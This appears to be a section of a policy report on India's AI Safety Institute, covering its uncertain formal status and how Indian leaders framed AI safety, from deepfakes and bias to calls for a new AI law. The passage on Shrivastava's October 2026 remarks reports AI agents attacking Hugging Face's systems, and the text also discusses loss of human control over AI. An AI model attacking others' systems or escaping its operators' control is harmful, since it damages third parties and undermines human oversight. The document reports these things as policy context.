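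But the names are poor evidence for this. In its December 2024 answer to O'Brien, the Ministry of Electronics and IT used "Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute" for the body that Vaishnaw announced six weeks later as the IndiaAI Safety Institute. Shrivastava, who works for the Mission, also linked the Mission's own projects to the formation of the "AI Safety Institute". Officials seem to use the names interchangeably, and the July release lists achievements in a way that makes duplication likely.

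A simpler explanation is that the institute has existed since about May 2025 as an activity inside the Mission, with a name, a mandate and a call for partners, but that the government has not yet formally constituted it. *India AI Governance Guidelines 2025*, a study note from the coaching company Vajiram & Ravi, draws a similar distinction between a physical institute, which did not yet exist, and an online one under the Mission. The note's basis for this is unknown, and none of the official statements in the table makes the distinction. Still, this explanation would allow one official to write "has been established" in 2025 and another to look forward to "formal constitution" in 2026 without either being wrong.

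On 13 April 2026, MeitY created the expert committee through a short office memorandum (an internal government order) with a file number, a list of members, terms of reference and the minister's approval. The ministry does not appear to have published a similar order for the institute, before or since. Creating the committee did not require an act of parliament, so waiting for legislation would not explain the delay.

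The comparison isn't exact, because setting up a committee of officials and professors takes little more than a list of names. An institute that employs researchers, signs contracts and holds money might need registration as a society or company, a budget and approval from the finance ministry, all of which take longer. An order can also go unreported for a while. The state broadcaster reported the expert committee on 18 April, five days after its creation. A similar delay could mean that a very recent order for the institute hasn't been reported yet, but it wouldn't easily explain the lack of any report since May 2025.

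In its July release, the government reports that the governance group, the expert committee and the institute "have been initiated". Using the same verb for all three nearly obscures the difference between the institute and the other two bodies, which by then had members, chairmen and published terms of reference.

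## How Indian leaders have described AI safety

While the institute had yet to be formally constituted, ministers and officials often spoke about AI safety in India and abroad. Their speeches are good evidence of the government's stated priorities but not of what the institute does, and some of the most prominent never mention it.

Until early 2026, Indian leaders mostly used "AI safety" to mean protection from harms that Indians already faced in daily life, such as deepfakes and biased systems, and they thought a new AI law was premature. From July 2026, they talked more about cyberattacks and advanced models and began to call for a law.

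### The techno-legal approach

Vaishnaw used the phrase "techno-legal approach" when he announced the institute in January 2025. The Ministry of Electronics & IT did not define the phrase in that day's release, though it listed real-time detection tools, measures against deepfakes and risk management as part of the Mission's safety work.

A definition came a year later, on 23 January 2026, when the office of the Principal Scientific Adviser, Ajay Kumar Sood, released a white paper on techno-legal governance. The framework combines basic legal safeguards, rules for particular sectors, technical controls and institutions, according to IANS's *Centre releases white paper on strengthening AI governance*. In a statement carried by Public TV, Sood said the approach "embeds legal, technical, and institutional safeguards into AI systems by design". According to a summary from Independent Directors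 Databank (2026), a site for company directors, laws that only set rules and punish breaches afterwards won't be enough because AI systems adapt, spread easily and cross borders, so developers should build the legal duty into the system itself.

Deepfakes are the clearest example. On the legal side, the government amended its IT rules in February 2026. Online platforms' new duties include labelling synthetic content and making it traceable, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The New Indian Express reports that platforms must also remove AI-generated content within three hours if a court or competent authority flags it. On the technical side, the government funds research at the IITs and elsewhere on deepfake detection, privacy and cybersecurity, according to Construction World's *India Unveils Risk-Based AI Governance Framework*. This research includes the three deepfake projects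 under the Safe and Trusted AI pillar.

A platform has to recognise a fake video before it can label it, and a detector can help with that but can't force the platform to act. The three-hour limit starts only when an authority flags the content, so someone has to spot the fake first, and a good detector would help them do it sooner.

The two sides match only partly so far, because the pillar has funded nothing under its watermarking theme. A watermark (a hidden signal that an AI system adds to its output) is a more obvious aid to labelling than a detector. Detection may also get harder. Vaishnaw said in October 2026 that deepfakes were improving fast and becoming harder for people to tell from genuine content.

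### Modi in Paris

Prime Minister Narendra Modi co-chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, 12 days after Vaishnaw announced the institute. His speech, published in full on PMIndia, the prime minister's website, does not mention the institute or use the word "safety".

Modi began with bias, saying that an AI app asked to draw someone writing with their left hand will probably draw a right-handed writer, because right-handed people dominate the training data. He called for datasets free from bias and for technology "rooted in local ecosystems". He mentioned cybersecurity, disinformation and deepfakes together in a single sentence.

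He spent more time on access to AI. He said governance meant promoting innovation as well as managing risk, and making sure that poorer countries could use AI, since they have the least computing power, talent, data and money. He described job losses as the most feared disruption but argued that technology changes work and does not eliminate it.

Near the end, Modi mentioned the worry that machines might become more intelligent than people. He answered that "no one holds the key to our collective future" except humans. The remark was a reassurance and a call for responsibility, but he did not propose testing advanced models or limiting what they could do.

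### Innovation over restraint

Abhishek Singh, then the IndiaAI Mission's chief executive, told a conference in Chennai by video on 7 October 2025 that the government had chosen to regulate only the harm AI might cause. He argued that early regulation might give big technology companies an advantage and hold back India's own industry and researchers (The Week, *To encourage innovation we chose to regulate only harm caused by AI*, 2025). The worry is reasonable because large companies can usually afford lawyers and compliance staff more easily than startups can, but it depends on how a law is written, since a law could exempt small developers.

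S. Krishnan, MeitY's secretary, took the same position when the ministry released the India AI Governance Guidelines the following month. He stressed that the government had deliberately avoided prescriptive regulation for the time being, according to the law firm AZB & Partners' *MeitY Releases India AI Governance Guidelines with Deliberate Focus on Enabling Innovation* (2025).

The guidelines have seven principles, which the government calls sutras: trust; people first; innovation over restraint; fairness and equity; accountability; "understandable by design"; and safety, resilience and sustainability (listed in Republic World's *India AI Governance Guidelines Issued for Safe, Responsible AI Use Across Sectors*). The Press Information Bureau's background paper explains each one. Under the safety principle, developers should build systems with safeguards against harm that can also detect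 anomalies and give early warning. "People first" includes meaningful human control wherever possible. Accountability should depend on what a company does, how much harm it risks and how careful it has been.

The third principle applies when these aims conflict: "All other things being equal, responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint." Read literally, this favours innovation only when other considerations are balanced, so a regulator with good evidence of danger could still act. The principle is harder to apply to a new system whose risks nobody has measured.

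The committee that drafted the guidelines listed a wide range of risks, including disinformation, cyberattacks, discrimination, misuse of personal data, market concentration, loss of control over AI systems, and threats to national security. It singled out children, because of exploitative recommendation systems, and women, because deepfakes target them disproportionately. Most of its remedies are mild, such as voluntary frameworks, audits and a national database of AI incidents. But for loss of control it recommended mandatory human oversight in sensitive and critical sectors, which is firmer than anything Modi had proposed in Paris. It left new laws on emerging risks to the long-term part of its action plan.

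The committee also wanted the government to give "the IndiaAI Safety Institute" adequate resources to conduct research, draft standards and develop test methods and benchmarks. That wording makes it less likely that the guidelines called for a second institute.

On 19 December 2025, the government told the Rajya Sabha that India did not need a single AI law covering every sector at that stage. It named bias, discrimination, unfair results, exclusion and lack of transparency as harms.

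### The Chennai meeting and the AI Impact Summit

IIT Madras and the IndiaAI Mission scheduled a safety conference in Chennai for 10 and 11 December 2025 to prepare for the AI Impact Summit. The Ministry of Electronics & IT's notice, *IIT Madras and IndiaAI Mission to Host Global Conclave* (2025), lists a day of talks and panels, plus a closed meeting of the summit's working group on safe and trusted AI, chaired by Balaraman Ravindran. The main proposal was an "AI Safety Commons" for the Global South, a shared collection of datasets, benchmarks and governance guidance.

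The idea is useful to a country that can't afford its own testing laboratory. If India built a test for harmful medical advice in several languages, for example, a health ministry elsewhere could adapt it. The notice lists fairness, accountability and misuse as the growing concerns. It does not mention the institute, even though producing benchmarks was part of the institute's first job and the Mission was co-hosting the event.

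Safety was one of seven themes at the summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Press Information Bureau's *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), published eight days before the opening, describes a working group for each theme. The other six covered skills, social inclusion, science, efficiency, access to AI resources, and economic development. The safety group aimed for trusted AI based on transparency, accountability and "shared safeguards for innovation". The bureau's account of that group does not mention dangerous capabilities or loss of control, though the November guidelines had included loss of control. The bureau also listed a proposed programme to make AI affordable for informal workers among India's efforts towards "safe and accountable AI", so the organisers were using the term broadly.

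The organisers placed language under social inclusion, presenting it mainly as a way to bring more people into AI. The paper highlights Bhashini, a government translation platform that supports 36 languages in text and 22 in speech, and a chatbot that answers farmers' questions about a benefits scheme in 11 regional languages. A safety researcher might also ask whether the farmers' chatbot makes more mistakes in some languages than in others.

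A summit speaker named Cucinelli departed from the hosts' emphasis. *AI Governance Debate Sharpens at Impact Summit*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, quotes Cucinelli, who warned that careful design was not enough because AI systems often fail after release, and called for stronger monitoring once they are in use.

### The argument over India's priorities

An opinion writer in ThePrint argues for concentrating on actual harm. Scrutiny would depend on the use, so a system for diagnosing cancer would face much stricter checks than one for writing advertisements. The writer wants the law to penalise bias, privacy violations, fraud and safety failures, but not to require prior approval for every algorithm. Most AI products do nothing very dangerous, so approving each one in advance would use up regulators' limited time.

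*The door is open*, a September 2026 opinion piece in the Hindustan Times, urged the government to shape AI safety in a way that benefits India and sets an example for other emerging economies. Sahiba's 2024 point that an Indian body would be well placed to find harms particular to India supports this view, since perhaps nobody else will look for them.

Critics object to the ranking of innovation above restraint and to the lack of testing. An analysis in The Wire argues that the third principle in effect creates a presumption in favour of releasing AI systems when regulators are uncertain. It adds that the new bodies are all within MeitY and have no statutory independence, clear enforcement powers or guaranteed seats for civil society. Mayank Vatsa's complaint that India had produced no AI safety benchmark relates more closely to the problem of advanced models. He also said that none of the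 scientific models used benchmarks developed independently in India, according to Business Standard.

The two sides are partly talking about different systems. Penalties after the event work reasonably well for a biased lending tool, because the harm is usually limited, investigators can trace it and the lender can correct it. They work less well for a model that could help someone attack a power grid, because the damage would be done before a court could impose a penalty. A regulator also can't classify a general-purpose model in advance by a single use. Somebody has to test such models before release, or at least before they reach critical systems. India could do this while keeping its lighter approach for everything else, but it would need people able to run the tests and an agreement with the companies that own the models. Its leaders said little about either before the summit.

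### The turn towards a law

On 3 July 2026, eight months after defending the absence of prescriptive rules, Krishnan said that India might now need a new AI law, but gave no timetable. He told a cybersecurity event in Delhi that existing laws had been adequate for the country's initial concerns about AI, such as deepfakes. He and Vaishnaw had always promised to look at regulation when the time was right, and he now said "it appears that the time is getting right", according to Kumar (2026), in *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*.

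Kirti Vardhan Singh, a junior foreign minister, told a United Nations meeting in Geneva on 7 July that India wanted AI to be safe, secure, trustworthy and inclusive (IANS, *India remains committed to shape safe AI future*, 2026). He called for human oversight, respect for human rights, and more help for developing countries to take part in writing the rules (ANI, *India Calls for Human-Centric AI Governance at UN Dialogue*, 2026). In New York that September, the foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, told a meeting of Global South countries that AI must not create new divides (Hindustan Times, *AI must not create new divides, Jaishankar tells Global South*, 2026).

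Sudeep Shrivastava, the Mission's chief operating officer, was more specific about advanced AI. At a telecoms conference in New Delhi on 7 October 2026, he cited the release of Claude Mythos, a model to which its American developer, Anthropic, had restricted access. He also cited an attack by AI agents from OpenAI, another American company, on the computer systems of Hugging Face, where developers share models. (Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.) He said these incidents showed a dire need for regulation and guardrails. Exactly a year earlier, Abhishek Singh had warned that regulation might help big technology companies.

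Shrivastava also argued that India, as a leader of the Global South, and other countries should be part of the consultations that lead to regulation. Xi Jinping and Donald Trump had met in Washington in late September and agreed to set up a channel for AI safety incidents and hold further talks. Modi had argued that poorer countries should have access to AI's benefits, and Shrivastava extended that argument to a voice in decisions about dangerous advanced systems. India's case would be stronger if it had its own test results to contribute. It also remained outside the international network in which national institutes compare their methods.

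The next day, 8 October, Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month, speaking at the Indian launch of a World Bank report. He said safety would be "the most important point" and deepfakes a major focus. He also named cybersecurity, harm to users, psychological disorders and the need for new skills. Unlike Shrivastava, he is not reported to have mentioned any particular advanced model.

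Even then, Vaishnaw kept to the techno-legal approach. He repeated that a law alone could not regulate AI and said that industry would have to do most of the work, according to Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* (2026). He also announced that government departments would buy AI only from an approved list of companies, to keep their use of it safe and within set limits. The institute would be a natural choice to vet those companies, but Vaishnaw does not appear to have given it that role.

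Vaishnaw went further on 23 October, saying that AI's risks had crossed a "threshold" that now called for legislation, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026). At the same event, he urged the countries with the top three or four AI ecosystems to agree on shared principles for evaluating the technology, and he wanted human oversight of all AI systems. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) contrasts his call for legislation with the government's statement to parliament ten months earlier and notes that he did not explain what had changed his mind. He probably counted India among the countries with the top AI ecosystems, since the government often cites a Stanford ranking that puts it in the top three. That group would be much smaller than the broad consultation Shrivastava had asked for two weeks before.

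### Which harms lead, and what has changed

The table sorts the main harms by when leaders and official documents raised them. It shows breadth of attention, not an exact count.

| Harm | January 2025 to February 2026 | July to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | Ministry's January 2025 release, Modi, guidelines, white paper | Krishnan, Vaishnaw |
| Bias | Ministry's January 2025 release, Modi, guidelines, statement to parliament, white paper | Little sign of it in reported speeches |
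| Exclusion, including by language | Ministry's January 2025 release, Modi, summit programme | Kirti Vardhan Singh, Jaishankar, Vaishnaw |
| Cyberattack | Modi (briefly), guidelines, white paper | Krishnan, Shrivastava, Vaishnaw |
| Dependence on foreign systems | Abhishek Singh (indirectly), guidelines (as market concentration) | A reported plan for critical sectors |
| Loss of human control | Modi (to reassure), guidelines | Shrivastava (through the Hugging Face example), calls for human oversight |

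Deepfakes have been the most prominent concern in Indian leaders' reported speeches both before and since the summit. Bias was almost as prominent before the summit but has since faded from the speeches. Leaders used to mention cybersecurity only in passing, but now give it as a main reason for regulating AI. They have raised exclusion throughout, usually as a matter of fair access and seldom as a fault that makes an AI system unsafe.

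Speeches about safety mention dependence on foreign systems less often, perhaps because the government treats it as industrial policy. That may be changing. Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) reported on 9 November that the government might ask sectors such as defence and aerospace to prefer Indian models and avoid foreign frontier systems. Using an Indian model would reduce the risk that a foreign supplier cuts off access, but an untested Indian model could fail just as badly as a foreign one.

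Loss of control is the concern Indian leaders raise least often, at least in safety researchers' usual sense of an AI system acting against its operators' wishes in ways they can't stop. Calls for human oversight are only weak evidence of this concern, since a bank can have an employee check each automated loan decision without anyone there fearing that the software will escape control.

The emphasis has therefore shifted more on law than on testing. Within a year, the government went from rejecting a general AI law to planning a consultation on one, and a senior Mission official cited specific incidents with advanced AI. But Vaishnaw's list of priorities still began with familiar harms to users, and he called for shared evaluation principles without setting out a plan for India to conduct any evaluations.

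### The delayed consultation paper

The consultation paper was due by about 8 November but had still not appeared on 6 December, when MeitY cited developments in advanced AI models. Hindustan Times linked the delay to global concerns about AI and encryption.

If the ministry's explanation is accurate, advanced models are now affecting the timing of Indian policy, and perhaps its content. A paper mainly about deepfakes and harm to users would need substantial additions to cover a model that could help break encryption. It would have to specify who may test such a model, whether a foreign developer must allow the test, and what happens if the model fails. But ministries often miss deadlines, and Vaishnaw had already made this one less definite on 23 October, when he spoke of the "coming weeks" without giving a date.
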